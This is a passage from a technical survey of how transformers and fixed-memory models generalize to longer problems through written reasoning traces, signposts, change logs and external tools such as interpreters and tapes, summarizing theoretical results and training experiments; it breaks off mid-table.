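The balance is 1 for the symbol now in the cell and 0 for every other symbol, because a cell has to lose a symbol before it can gain the same symbol again. The model therefore identifies the cell's current symbol as 0 and writes 0→1, followed by the new state Q, the signpost s2 and another separator. The next signpost is always the current one, the one before it or the one after it, so the model never has to search for a place in the text.

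The model would get wrong answers from the counts if the log included changes that had no effect. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) finds the same condition for checking plans. In one example, one action adds balls of some colour to a bag and another removes all balls of that colour. Suppose the bag starts empty, and the rules forbid adding a colour that is already there or removing one that is not. Then red is in the bag exactly when additions of red outnumber removals. Without these rules, only the last action on red matters, so the sequence "add, add, remove" leaves no red balls even though additions outnumber removals. The paper proves that the idealized learner can learn to check plans of any length when every action changes what it lists, and that this fails for some planning problems without that property.

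Sarrof and colleagues also extended the theory to vocabularies that grow, using a language called C\*-RASP. The language has a fixed alphabet for things like actions and states, and an unlimited supply of names for objects. A program can test whether two names are equal or a small fixed distance apart in the list of names, but it cannot treat any particular name differently from the others. Training examples start from random points in the list so that short problems, which use only a few names each, together cover all the names the model will need later.

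Kraus and colleagues prove that, with such a vocabulary, the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine. The training length needed may depend on how far the test length exceeds it, but the guarantee holds however fast the test length grows relative to the training length. The trace length is at most a constant times the number of tapes times the sum of the machine's running time and the input length. With one tape and a 50-symbol input, 1,000 steps take 4,000 tokens, and writing out the result takes at most 2,102 more. This is reasonably short compared with Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, which needs one token per step.

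The main drawback is the vocabulary the signposts require. Spelling them in ordinary digits would not help in theory, because ten digits are a finite alphabet and the TC0 limit would apply again. Real models have a fixed vocabulary but also a fixed context window, and Kraus and colleagues point out that half as many signposts as the window has tokens would be enough, or 128,000 for a window of 256,000 tokens. Each signpost would need training. It is also unclear how to log changes for problems that do not resemble a tape. The guarantee again concerns the idealized learner. In small models that Kraus and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, both devices improved length generalization, but they leave open how ordinary training could achieve it reliably.

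### Changing the position encodings instead

Jiang and colleagues had already found a way to simulate any Turing machine with a finite vocabulary. They began with counter machines, whose memory consists of a few numbers that the machine can increase, decrease and compare with zero. Each token in the chain records one transition of the machine. The model finds a counter's current value by adding the effects of all the transitions so far to its initial value. To check parity, for example, the machine can start with the number of 1s, repeatedly subtract 2, and accept if it reaches exactly zero.

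Three additional counters are enough to make such a machine as powerful as a Turing machine. But the machine receives only a count of each letter in the input, so this method works when the order of the letters does not matter or is fixed in advance. The method covers every computable property of a string of *a*s, such as whether its length is prime, but it cannot recognize palindromes of every length.

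This is consistent with the TC0 limit, even though many computable properties of numbers are far harder than TC0 seems to allow. The lookup table in the proof can differ for each input length, and it doesn't have to be efficiently computable. Only one string of *a*s has any given length, so a table with a single entry is enough. The limit therefore matters mainly for problems with many possible inputs of the same length.

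To handle arbitrary text, Jiang and colleagues add a position encoding that links an early position *i* to a later position *j* if a certain digit in the binary form of *j* is 1. The model first writes meaningless padding until the length of the text, in binary, shows which input positions contain the letter *a*. It then does the same for each other letter. Together, these lengths describe the whole input as numbers that a counter machine can work with.

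The construction is impractical. An input of 20 letters requires more than two million tokens of padding before the real computation begins, and each extra letter doubles that number. Kraus and colleagues add that nobody has used this position encoding to train a language model, and that counter machines can be slower than the Turing machines they simulate.

Jiang and colleagues did train small transformers with it, on five arithmetic tasks such as recognizing primes and checking multiplications. The training inputs had lengths up to 100 and the test inputs up to 300. With numbers in binary and the special encoding, accuracy was 100% at all lengths. Without the encoding, it was between 64% and 95% within the training range and below 1% beyond it. When numbers were written as rows of identical letters, accuracy stayed above 99% with no position encoding. These results suggest that the form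 of the input and the position encoding can determine whether a model generalizes to longer inputs, even when the arithmetic is the same.

### What gradient descent can learn

Nobody can run the idealized learner. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) instead analyses gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error. The transformer it analyses has one layer and no position encodings.

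Each problem is a list of statements such as *x*₁ = *g*₁(*x*₀) and *x*₂ = *g*₂(*x*₁), where each *g* is an action that changes a value. The chain of thought gives the value of each variable in turn. To find *x*₅, the model has to look up the statement that derives *x*₅ from *x*₄ and the value it has already written for *x*₄. Attention performs both lookups, and the feed-forward network applies the action.

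Applying an action is no harder in a long problem, but finding it is harder, because attention gives every irrelevant statement a little weight. If each irrelevant statement gets a thousandth of the combined weight of the two relevant ones, a hundred of them take up about 9% of the attention. If each gets a hundredth, they take up half. How far the model generalizes therefore depends on how sharply training on short problems focuses its attention.

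Huang, Wen and colleagues find that whether reasoning carries over to longer problems depends on the algebra of the actions. On a dial with six positions, for example, only one turn takes the dial from position 2 to position 5, and the same is true for any other pair of positions. Mathematicians call such actions simply transitive. For these actions, a model trained on problems with one and two steps can solve problems with up to about *d*ᶜ steps, where *d* is the size of the vocabulary and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

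Now suppose the actions rearrange five objects and the model follows only one of them. Of the 120 rearrangements, 24 move an object from position 2 to position 5, so a model that looks up the wrong statement may still get the right answer. Training can therefore reach a low error before the model's attention is sharply focused. For this case, Huang, Wen and colleagues prove only that the model generalizes to twice its training length. They do not prove that it fails on longer problems, though it did much worse than the dial model in their experiments.

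The number of misleading statements cannot fully explain the difference in those experiments, because the rates are similar. A random rearrangement of five objects makes the required move one time in five, and a random turn of a six-position dial does so one time in six. Another difference, found in the proof, may matter more. For the dial, the network learns a separate neuron for each pair of turn and current position, and the turn and position contribute equally. For rearrangements, one neuron serves all 24 actions that make the same move, and the action contributes much more than the current position. This makes it harder for training to keep the two lookups balanced.

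How the actions affect the tracked value matters more than which group they form. The same 120 rearrangements are simply transitive if the model tracks the whole row of objects, because only one of them turns a given row into another. Huang, Wen and colleagues tested only the dial and the single object.

The models were trained on problems with five steps. On the dial task, accuracy stayed near perfect up to 160 steps. The theorems apply to accuracy when the correct earlier values are supplied, but in the experiments the models had to write every value themselves. On the rearrangement task, attention to the relevant statement weakened in longer problems, especially near the end of the list.

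These results don't break the TC0 limit, even though following one of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, because every step has its own variable name and longer problems therefore need a larger vocabulary. The variable names serve the same purpose as signposts. Each variable receives only one value, so the model never has to find the latest of several. Every new value depends on two earlier statements, which makes the task similar to those in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in LLMs*. That paper shows that an idealized transformer generalizes when each token depends on a small, fixed number of earlier ones.

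### Training on the model's own solutions

A model that reliably solves problems twice as long as those in its training data can produce its own training data for the next stage. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that this lets a model generalize to longer problems in the rearrangement task. In each round, the model solves new problems twice as long as the previous ones and then trains on its solutions, so about ten rounds are enough to go from two steps to a thousand. The only limit in their setting is the number of variable names.

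In the experiment, a model trained on correct five-step solutions generated the training solutions for ten-step problems, and further rounds covered 20 and 40 steps. The final model was nearly perfect up to 160 steps, about as good as the dial model. None of its training solutions longer than five steps came from an outside source, though it did need a supply of longer problems. The proof relies on the model's solutions being correct at each new length. If a model makes many mistakes at double its training length, the next round trains it on those mistakes.

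## Theory: what an external tool adds

A tool can store text outside the model and carry out steps that the model would otherwise have to write. A transformer's memory already grows with its context, so external storage helps a transformer less than it helps a fixed-memory model, which eventually runs out of room.

### A memory with 1,024 states

A model with a fixed memory of ten bits has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible memory states. After the model reads a problem, everything it writes depends only on its memory state, so it can give at most 1,024 different answers.

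The sum of two three-digit numbers can be anything from 200 to 1,998, so there are 1,799 possible sums. The model can produce at most 1,024 of them, so it misses at least 775. Sums near the middle of the range are the most common, so the best possible model produces the 1,024 sums closest to the middle and solves 81% of random problems. With four-digit numbers, the best possible model solves 11% of problems, and with five-digit numbers it solves 1%.

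Written reasoning does not raise these figures. Each reasoning token moves the memory to a new state, but the answer must still begin from one of only 1,024 states. A single tool call does not help either, because even if a calculator returns the correct sum, the model must compress it into ten bits before writing it out. Randomness does not help because the model can do no better than always writing the most probable answer for each state.

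Malach and colleagues prove this for all tasks in which the smallest set of answers that covers some share α of the probability grows without limit as the problems get larger. Addition and sorting qualify, as does repairing code when larger problems need more changed lines. For any fixed-memory model that uses only written reasoning, or reasoning and one tool call, there is a problem size beyond which the error rate is at least 1 − α. For sums of random numbers, α can be arbitrarily small, so accuracy falls towards zero. The theorem covers recurrent networks, state space models, and transformers in which every layer attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens.

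For models of practical size, the limit is very high. A million bits of memory could distinguish all sums of up to about 300,000 digits, so a shortage of memory cannot explain why such a model fails at 20 digits. The theorem also assumes that the model itself writes out the answer. The limit does not apply if a program saves its result to a file for the user, because the result never passes through the model's memory.

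### One-word answers

A problem with a one-word answer can also require more than a fixed memory can hold. Suppose the ten-bit model reads two strings of 11 bits and has to decide whether they are equal. There are 2,048 possible first strings but only 1,024 memory states, so at least two first strings leave the memory in the same state. If the second string is one of these two, the model gives the same answer whichever came first, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* to show that comparing two strings of *n* bits takes at least 2ⁿ states.

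Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, prove similar limits for recurrent models whose memory may grow, but more slowly than the input. However much reasoning such a model writes out, it cannot report the token at a given position when the question comes after the text.

The need for memory is less obvious in some problems, such as deciding whether a network is a tree (connected, with no loops). Suppose there are two hubs and a numbered row of other points, each linked to one hub. The last link joins two neighbours in the row. It connects everything into a tree if the neighbours belong to different hubs, and closes a loop if they share one. The last link could join any two neighbours, so the model has to store whether each pair shares a hub. A transformer can solve the problem with a chain of thought whose length is proportional to the number of points.

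For these problems, one call to an interpreter is enough if the interpreter can read the input directly, because the model only has to store one word of output.

### Which tools are enough

Some tools add almost nothing to what a fixed-memory model can solve. Zubić and colleagues consider tools that have a finite number of internal states and exchange a finite set of commands and replies with the model. A larger model can simulate the original model and the tool together by tracking both their states. For example, a model with 1,024 states and a tool with 16 are equivalent to a single model with 16,384 states, so the tool adds only four bits of memory to the model's ten.

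An unlimited tape removes the limit, even if the model can only read, write and move one cell at a time. To compare two strings, the model marks one bit of the first string, moves to the corresponding bit of the second, checks it, and moves back. The same small model can do this for strings of any length. The computation still needs as much memory as before, but the tape now provides it. Zubić and colleagues leave open how much power many intermediate tools, such as counters and stacks, would add.

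A tool with access to the whole text may still fail if its commands are too limited. Wen and colleagues consider a tool that takes a token and returns the one after it. If every second token in a text is the same filler, looking up any non-filler token returns the filler, and the model cannot find the token at position 40. A tool that searches the text with regular expressions, which are patterns that can describe context and position, is powerful enough. With this tool and written reasoning, recurrent models whose memory grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve every problem that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. Adding one transformer layer to the model has the same effect as adding the search tool.

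### The control unit of a Turing machine

Malach and colleagues prove that a fixed-memory model with an external tape can also learn from short problems how to solve long ones. The tape initially holds the input, and a pointer marks one cell. The model can read the cell, write a symbol in it, or move the pointer one cell left or right.

The tool serves as the tape of a Turing machine, so the model only has to apply the machine's rules. For example, six rules are enough to add 1 to a binary number, if the pointer starts on the first digit and the cells on either side of the number are blank.

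| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| find end | 0 | 0 | right | find end |
| find end | 1 | 1 | right | find end |
| find end | blank | blank | left | add |
| add | 1 | 0 | left | add |
| add | 0 | 1 | left | done |
| add | blank | 1 | left | done |

At each step, the model writes the current state as a thought and issues a read command. The tool returns a symbol, and the model issues the write and move commands that the matching rule prescribes. When the machine has finished, a few more rules return the pointer to the start of the number, and the model reads the result from the tape and copies it into its answer one symbol at a time. The model needs to retain only a state and a symbol at any point, however long the number is, whereas with a single tool call it would have to retain the whole result.

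The learner in the proof stores every combination of state and symbol in its training traces, together with the commands and the new state that follow. When it sees a stored combination again, it repeats the stored response, and otherwise it stops. The traces for adding 1 to the numbers 1 and 10 have four steps each and together contain all six rules in the table, so after training on these two traces, the learner can correctly add 1 to a number with a million digits.

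The theorem states that such traces exist for every computable task whose set of likely answers keeps growing. For any tolerated error, some training length is enough to keep the learner within that error on all longer problems. Malach and colleagues also give the number of traces needed. If a machine has *M* combinations of state and symbol, then *M* ln(*M*/δ)/ε traces at each training length keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For six combinations, an error of 1% and a confidence of 99%, this is about 3,840 traces per length. The formula does not give the required training length. If a rule only matters in problems with more than 50 digits, the training data must include problems of that size.

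This approach avoids the two operations that make written simulations of a Turing machine hard to learn. The pointer stays where the model left it, so the model does not have to find its place among identical symbols. A read command returns the latest value of a cell, so the model does not have to work it out from a log of changes. A finite alphabet is therefore enough, without the signposts that Kraus and colleagues needed. Each new token depends only on the last few, so the idealized transformer learner from the previous section should also learn from such traces, although Malach and colleagues prove their theorem only for fixed-memory models.

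The guarantee applies to a learner that matches strings, and nobody trains language models that way. Malach and colleagues expect similar results for gradient descent on a simple recurrent network but do not prove any. Their Mamba models, which they trained in the ordinary way, did learn to add five-digit numbers and could then add 1,000-digit numbers. The traces also have to be written for the task by someone who already has an algorithm and can express it in the tape's commands, so the theorem covers learning to carry out a known procedure, not discovering one.

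It also assumes that the model makes no random mistakes. An external memory stores information for the model, but the model still has to carry out every step. Adding 1 to a string of a thousand 1s takes 2,002 steps with the rules above. If a trained model got each step right 99.9% of the time, it would get all of them right in only 13% of attempts.

### Traces that a model is likely to produce

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, study which traces a model produces with non-negligible probability, because a solution is of little use if the model almost never produces it. They start from an earlier result about reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers among its own attempts. In theory, this training can change how often a model produces a trace, but a trace with probability zero stays at zero. Language models usually give every possible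 text at least a tiny probability, so Lin and Xu set a threshold ε and count only traces at least that probable.

Their first theorem states that, for some threshold and some problems, a tool strictly enlarges this set of traces. The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that assigns each input a random string of *m* bits and returns that same string every time. The problem is to report the string for a given input. A model with access to the box looks it up, while a model without access has to guess and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. For 256 bits, that is about one chance in 10⁷⁷, so a threshold can easily be set between the two models' probabilities of success.

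For the set to grow, the model with the tool must also keep all the traces that the text-only model produces. Lin and Xu argue that it can do so by never calling the tool. But a model that calls its tool half the time produces text-only traces less often, and some could fall below the threshold. This part of the theorem therefore describes what a model with a tool could do under a suitable policy and need not hold for every trained model.

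A more serious limitation is that a random oracle supplies information as well as computation. Its strings are arbitrary facts that reasoning could not reveal, so the proof would work equally well if the tool were a lookup table of such facts. The proof therefore does not show that running code lets a model solve problems that it could not solve by writing out its reasoning.

Lin and Xu describe the random oracle as an idealized version of real hash functions such as SHA-256, which turn any input into a string that looks random. But SHA-256 is a published series of simple operations on 32-bit numbers, and a model could in principle write them all out. If the calculation took 10,000 written steps, about one attempt in 22,000 would succeed at 99.9% accuracy per step, and more than one in three at 99.99%. An interpreter would do the same calculation, only far more reliably and with far fewer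 tokens.

### Token efficiency

Lin and Xu's second argument is that a program can take far fewer tokens than the same procedure written out in prose. Their example is a loop that checks ten million numbers. The program takes a few dozen tokens, and changing ten million to a billion barely lengthens it. In prose, the model has to write out every check. Even at one token per check, the text would fill a 256,000-token context window 39 times.

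A strategy is feasible under a token budget if the model can produce at least one trace that follows the strategy and fits the budget. A theorem states that, for sufficiently large problems, a model with an interpreter has strictly more feasible strategies than the same model without one. This is because, for any budget, writing out the steps for a large enough problem exceeds the budget, while the program remains short.

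However, besides the program's length, Lin and Xu count the prompt and everything that passes between the model and the tool, and these can grow with the problem too.

| Problem | Input | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the primes below ten million by checking each number | one sentence | ten million checks | one number |
| Solve 1,000 linear equations with 1,000 unknowns | about a million numbers | about 333 million multiplications | 1,000 numbers |
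| Add two 1,000-digit numbers | 2,000 digits | 1,000 columns | about 1,000 digits |
| List the moves for a Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs | one sentence | 1,048,575 moves | 1,048,575 moves |

An interpreter runs the steps of a calculation, so the model does not have to write them out as tokens. In the prime-counting problem, those steps would account for almost all the tokens. The linear equations do not fit in a 256,000-token window even with an interpreter, unless they are stored in a file. In the Tower of Hanoi, the answer is as long as the calculation, so an interpreter saves few tokens unless the program writes the moves to a file.

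For the addition problem, using the interpreter can take more tokens than written arithmetic. If the digits are in the prompt, the model has to copy 2,000 of them into the program, read about 1,000 digits of output, and repeat those in its answer.

The theorem also compares different ways of carrying out the same strategy, but a text-only model may have a better strategy. For example, adding the numbers from one to ten million in a loop takes ten million steps, but a formula gives the answer in one line. Only lower bounds such as those of Amiri and colleagues rule out such shortcuts.

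A strategy counts as feasible if the model produces a suitable trace with any probability above zero. Language models usually give every text some probability, so feasibility depends mainly on whether a short enough trace exists. A model may therefore be very unlikely to write the program even when the strategy is feasible.

### One transformer with a fixed window

Kolaitis and Sengupta note that transformers with unlimited written reasoning can simulate any Turing machine. In principle, an interpreter therefore does not let a transformer solve any additional problems. But these simulations usually assume that the context window or the numerical precision grows with the problem, and neither does in any deployed model.

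Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that such proofs describe a family of ever larger models. They analyse one model with a fixed window and fixed precision, and find that its power depends on how the surrounding system handles text that no longer fits in the window.

- If the system replaces old text with a short summary, the model and its summaries have a fixed amount of memory between them. They can recognize only regular languages, just like a fixed-memory model.
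- If the system treats the text as a queue, in which the model reads the oldest tokens and adds new ones at the end, the model can solve whatever a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to the input.
- If the model can read and write an external memory, the system can simulate any Turing machine.

The limit on summaries is compatible with Brösamle and Eckstein's result, because their summaries have to be long enough to hold all the information the computation will need later.

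Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, show that fixed precision limits a transformer even when its context window is unlimited. Rounded position encodings eventually repeat, and very small attention weights round to zero. Beyond some length, a fixed transformer cannot correctly evaluate every sum of the form 1 + 1 + … + 1, even with written reasoning.

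Unlimited precision removes the rounding but not the dilution of attention. In a transformer with *L* layers, changing one token other than the last in a text of *n* tokens changes the output scores by at most a constant times (ln *n*)^(*L*−1)/*n*. This bound shrinks towards zero as the text grows, so two long sums that differ in one digit produce almost the same scores. The model therefore cannot keep the right token ahead of the others by any fixed margin. Whether an unlimited-precision transformer could be universal without such a margin remains open.

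Qiao and colleagues prove that a transformer with fixed precision can simulate any given Turing machine if it runs in a loop with an external memory and a few simple tools. The tools fetch the part of the memory that each step needs and write the result back. The transformer still has to supply the machine's rules, but it contributes less when the tools are more powerful. Cui and colleagues point out that a system that can run Python programs is universal whatever model it uses, so its universality reveals little about the model.

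### What each route changes

The table compares written reasoning with the main kinds of tool use. It assumes that the interpreter can read the input directly and has as much memory as it needs.

| Setup | What it can solve in principle | What the model has to get right | Where the working memory is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, written reasoning | any computable problem, if window and precision can grow | every step | context |
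| Transformer, interpreter | any computable problem | the program and any copied data | interpreter and files |
| Fixed-memory model, written reasoning | only what a finite-state machine can solve | every step | fixed internal state |
| Fixed-memory model, one interpreter call | computable problems, if the answer fits in its memory or the program delivers it | the program and any answer it repeats | interpreter |
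| Fixed-memory model, interactive tape | any computable problem | every step | tape |

An interpreter lowers the error rate by reducing the number of steps the model carries out itself. A memory tool leaves that number unchanged but can make each step easier. Qiao and colleagues tested such a tool on arithmetic expressions. The tool fetched one operation at a time and put the model's result back into the expression, without doing any arithmetic. On expressions with 30 operations, three models were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate with the tool than with written reasoning alone. On short expressions, it sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy. For one model, it reduced mathematical errors on 1,300 expressions from 341 to 126, but truncated or badly formatted outputs rose from 11 to 90.

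Neither written reasoning nor an interpreter can solve undecidable problems, such as determining for every program whether it will eventually stop. An ordinary computer can simulate the model and the interpreter together, so the combination can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't.

An interpreter doesn't reduce the number of steps in an algorithm. It can check ten million cases quickly, but 2¹⁰⁰ cases would take about 40 trillion years at a billion checks per second. Solving such a problem requires a better algorithm, which the model has to find before writing the program.

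## Training experiments: short written reasoning tested on longer problems

The theory so far mostly concerns weights chosen by hand or learning algorithms that nobody can run. In a training experiment, researchers generate short problems with written solutions, train a model on them in the ordinary way, and test it on longer problems. Unlike outsiders studying a commercial model, they know exactly which lengths the model has seen and can change the format of the solutions while keeping everything else the same.

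These experiments are less realistic, however. Most of the models are small and most of the problems are artificial. Researchers also supply the reasoning traces, whereas in many current reasoning models the traces are shaped through reinforcement learning. The experiments can show whether a format helps or hurts, but not how large the effect would be in a deployed system.

### Losing the place in a longer input

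In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pretrained LaMDA language models on the parity of strings of up to about 20 digits and tested them on strings of up to 40. When the models had to answer immediately, accuracy fell quickly beyond the training length. A model with 64 billion parameters did about as badly as one with 244 million.

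Unfamiliar positions in the text cannot fully explain this. In another test, every string had 30 digits and only the number of ones varied. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones were perfect within that range but no better than guessing outside it. Anil and colleagues conclude that the models counted the ones in parallel and learned which answer went with each count, which does not help with a count that was not in training.

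Models trained to write the running parity were almost perfect up to the training length but failed beyond it. On longer strings, they made mistakes even in the first few steps, which they got right on shorter strings. Those steps apply the same rule in both cases, so the models had probably failed to find the right digit. Padding the text so that each digit was always the same distance from its step in the trace helped, but large errors remained.

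Chance also affects the results. Models trained on the same data to almost the same loss could perform very differently on longer strings if their learning rates or batch sizes differed. One failed training run is therefore weak evidence that a format cannot work.

Prompting worked better. When Anil and colleagues gave the largest LaMDA model, with 128 billion parameters, a few worked examples with four coin flips each, it could follow up to 20 flips far more accurately than by guessing, without any fine-tuning. They credit this to learning from examples in the prompt. But they also numbered every flip, in both the question and the solution, so the model could find the next flip by its number. Numbering alone was not enough, since fine-tuning on numbered flips without examples in the prompt made the model better on short problems and worse on long ones.

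### Adding signposts and logging changes

Later experiments changed the format of the text more than the size of the model. Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters on problems of length up to 30 and tested them on lengths up to 60. They compared plain traces with traces that use signposts, which label places in the input, and change logs, which record old and new values.

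| Task | Plain trace | Changed trace |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of 0010100 | `E E O O E E E` | `E O E` |
| Value of "false OR NOT (false AND true)" | `F F T F T T` | `0 F, 1 F, 2 T, 3 F, 4 T, 5 T` |
| Swap the contents of boxes E and A | all five boxes and their contents | `E: Apple→Book, A: Book→Apple` |

On parity, models with the plain trace failed on longer strings, while those that logged only the changes stayed accurate up to twice the training length. Models were clearly better at evaluating true/false formulas with signposts. The box task is the five-object problem S5, with one swap per instruction. With signposts alone, models generalized to about 1.7 times the training length, or roughly 50 swaps, and they did even better when they also logged changes.

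The signposts in the formula task give the model the order of evaluation by numbering the parts of the formula, and they list the numbers of the parts that each operator needs. A model with the plain format has to work this out from the brackets. The experiment therefore shows that a model can follow a given order through a longer formula, but not that it can find the order itself.

Kraus and colleagues also looked at the first error in each trace, using a version of the box task with only two kinds of object. Signposts greatly reduced errors in copying the right instruction. On long problems, most of the remaining errors were wrong updates to the boxes' contents, and these stayed rare when the model logged changes. This fits the theory, in which signposts and logs solve two separate problems.

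The reported accuracies are higher than a typical training run would give. For each format, Kraus and colleagues trained models from seven random starting points, tried three training settings, and reported the best three models. They chose these using a separate set of problems, some longer than those in training. Because they did this for every format, the comparison between formats is more reliable than the accuracies. When they raised the training length to 50, the parity and formula results were similar. On the box task, only one model generalized, and it used both signposts and logs. They suspect the models needed more training.

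They then tried the same ideas on three pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, without further training. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and ordinary numbers served as signposts. On formulas and box swaps of length 10 to 30, signposts generally raised accuracy, especially on longer problems. Without signposts, the models sometimes did worse than guessing because they stopped following the instructions.

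In another test, the models read a list of variable assignments and had to give some of the final values without writing out any reasoning. All three did much better when comments such as `# node_a: 9 -> 0` recorded each change. The researchers wrote these comments, so the test shows that models can use such a log but doesn't show whether they would write a correct one themselves.

### Copying everything the next step needs

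A model does not have to search a long text if each step repeats what the next one needs. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* uses this idea. Each line of the trace copies the previous line with a few small changes, like the tape of a Turing machine from one step to the next. This is the trace for 4324 + 139:

| Line | Calculation |
|---|---|
| `4324+139` | |
| `432e+13j(1,3)` | 4 + 9 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1 |
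| `43c+1d(0,63)` | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| `4d+b(0,463)` | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| `e+^(0,4463)` | 4 + nothing = 4 |
| `4463` | |

The letters *a* to *j* stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column the model is adding. The brackets contain the carry and the part of the answer found so far. In the next line, the marked digits disappear.

The models had 150 million parameters and used two kinds of attention heads to handle position. Some heads attended to at most the last eight tokens, while the others attended to the whole window but received no position information. This combination had already worked well for copying text. At test time, the models attended to at most the previous 600 tokens, enough to cover at least the previous line.

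| Task | Training length | Test length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | up to 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Multiplying by a one-digit number | up to 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Multiplying by a three-digit number | up to 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Fitting a linear formula to data, one example at a time | up to 50 examples | 80 examples | 95% |

Models did much worse on longer sums without a trace or with other position schemes. Accuracy on the longest sums also varied considerably among five training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

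Adding two 100-digit numbers in this format takes about 16,000 characters because the model copies all the remaining digits for each column. A log of changes avoids this copying.

The proof behind the method also excludes repetitive text, which is hard to copy reliably. The experiments used random digits, which rarely cause this problem. A random 100-digit number has less than a 0.5% chance of containing the same six-digit sequence twice, whereas a number such as 121212… repeats the same sequences throughout. High accuracy on random numbers is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on repetitive ones. Kraus and colleagues add that a method with this restriction cannot simulate every Turing machine.

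The most general experiment used ten randomly generated Turing machines. For each machine, a model learned from tapes of up to 50 symbols to predict the tape after one step, and it was almost perfect on tapes two to three times as long. But the experiment does not show whether the models could run a machine for many steps without an error.

### Leaving out steps

In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how detailed a trace has to be. In their format, too, each step repeats the part of the input it uses, the earlier results it depends on, and the running result. They trained six-layer transformers on two tasks. One was to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list, which is 3 for the list 2, 9, 5, 7 (the subsequence is 2, 5, 7). The other was to count the ways to reach the end of a row in steps of one, two or three places when some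 places are forbidden.

| Task | Training lengths | Test length | Answer at once | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing subsequence | 4 and 16 | 10 | 14% | 75% |
| Counting paths | 20 and 40 | 30 | 21% | 81% |

These two tasks show that a model that answers at once can fail on a length missing from its training data, even when it has seen both shorter and longer problems. They do not show whether a model can go beyond its longest training problem, because the test lengths lie between the training lengths. More data hardly helped the models that answered at once, which still reached only about 30% on the new length with ten million examples. The advantage of traces may be larger than the table shows, because a model that wrote a trace also had to get the intermediate results right.

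Wang and colleagues then removed steps from the training traces at random. The more steps they removed, the less accurate the models were on new lengths, while accuracy on the training lengths fell much less. Random gaps differ from larger steps because the model cannot predict which steps to skip, but in preliminary tests, removing a fixed portion of each trace also lowered accuracy on new lengths.

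How much detail a model needs to write probably depends on the task. Amiri and colleagues' parity models still worked when they wrote only every second or third running value. Two binary digits have only four possible combinations, so a model can easily handle both at once. Combining two steps is harder when each step depends on several earlier results.

### One training length or many

The failures were most extreme when all training problems had the same length. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models to apply two operations to strings of letters. One shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end of the string. To apply the first and then the second to APPL, the model writes NCCY and then CCYN.

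Models trained only on four-letter strings were always right on four letters and always wrong on two, three, five or six. Zhao and colleagues measured the size of the errors by edit distance, the share of letters one would have to add, remove or replace to correct an answer. The last column below gives the smallest possible distance for an answer of exactly four letters, as a share of the longer string's length.

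| Letters in the problem | Correct answers | Average edit distance | Smallest possible with four letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 2 of 4 = 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 25% | 1 of 4 = 25% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 20% | 1 of 5 = 20% |
| 6 | 0% | 33% | 2 of 6 = 33% |

The answers were almost as close to correct as four-letter answers can be. In one example, the correct answer was TYYDV and the model wrote TYYV. The models had apparently learned the operations, but also learned to write four letters, as in every training example. Their intermediate strings were mostly further from correct than their answers, so the written reasoning did not fully match the result.

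Models with up to three billion parameters, trained from scratch, showed the same pattern as the smaller ones, some of which had only 62,000. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on problems with exactly two operations. Both models scored 100% on problems with two operations and 0% on problems with one. On problems with three, they scored 0% and 0.26%.

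The training data is a more serious limitation than the size of the models. The pretrained models were trained on about three million examples, counting repeats, and every one had two operations, so nothing in the data showed that the number could vary. By contrast, Kraus and colleagues trained on many lengths up to 30, and the Turing Programs models were trained on numbers of 2 to 50 digits. When Zhao and colleagues arranged the training text to give models trained from scratch a range of effective lengths, accuracy on new string lengths improved.

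Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from its training data and fails as test problems move away from that data. They support this with a theorem that bounds test error using the distance between the training and test problems. But their measure of distance is at its maximum of 1 whenever the two sets do not overlap. This is the case both when models train on four letters and are tested on five, and when they train on parity problems of up to 30 digits and are tested on 31 to 60. In the parity experiment, models with one format succeeded and models with another failed at that same distance, so the theorem cannot explain which models generalize.

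### When answering at once works better

In all these experiments, writing out steps worked on longer problems only with the right format and range of training lengths. Plain parity traces failed, as did traces with missing steps and traces that were always the same length. But none of these studies found that models did better on longer problems without a trace.

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, did find such cases. They generated 23 million statements in propositional logic, which combines simple statements with words such as "and", "or" and "implies". Some models learned to decide at once whether a statement is always true, while others first wrote a proof in Lean, a language whose steps a computer can check. The proofs include dead ends, after which the search returns to an earlier point. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with up to 32 billion parameters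 on the shorter half of the proofs and tested them on the longer half.

They describe each set of problems by its depth, the number of steps in a proof, and its breadth, the number of different statements of a given size.

| Statements | Shape | Better on longer proofs |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | broad and shallow | writing a proof |
| Only "implies" | broad and fairly shallow | writing a proof |
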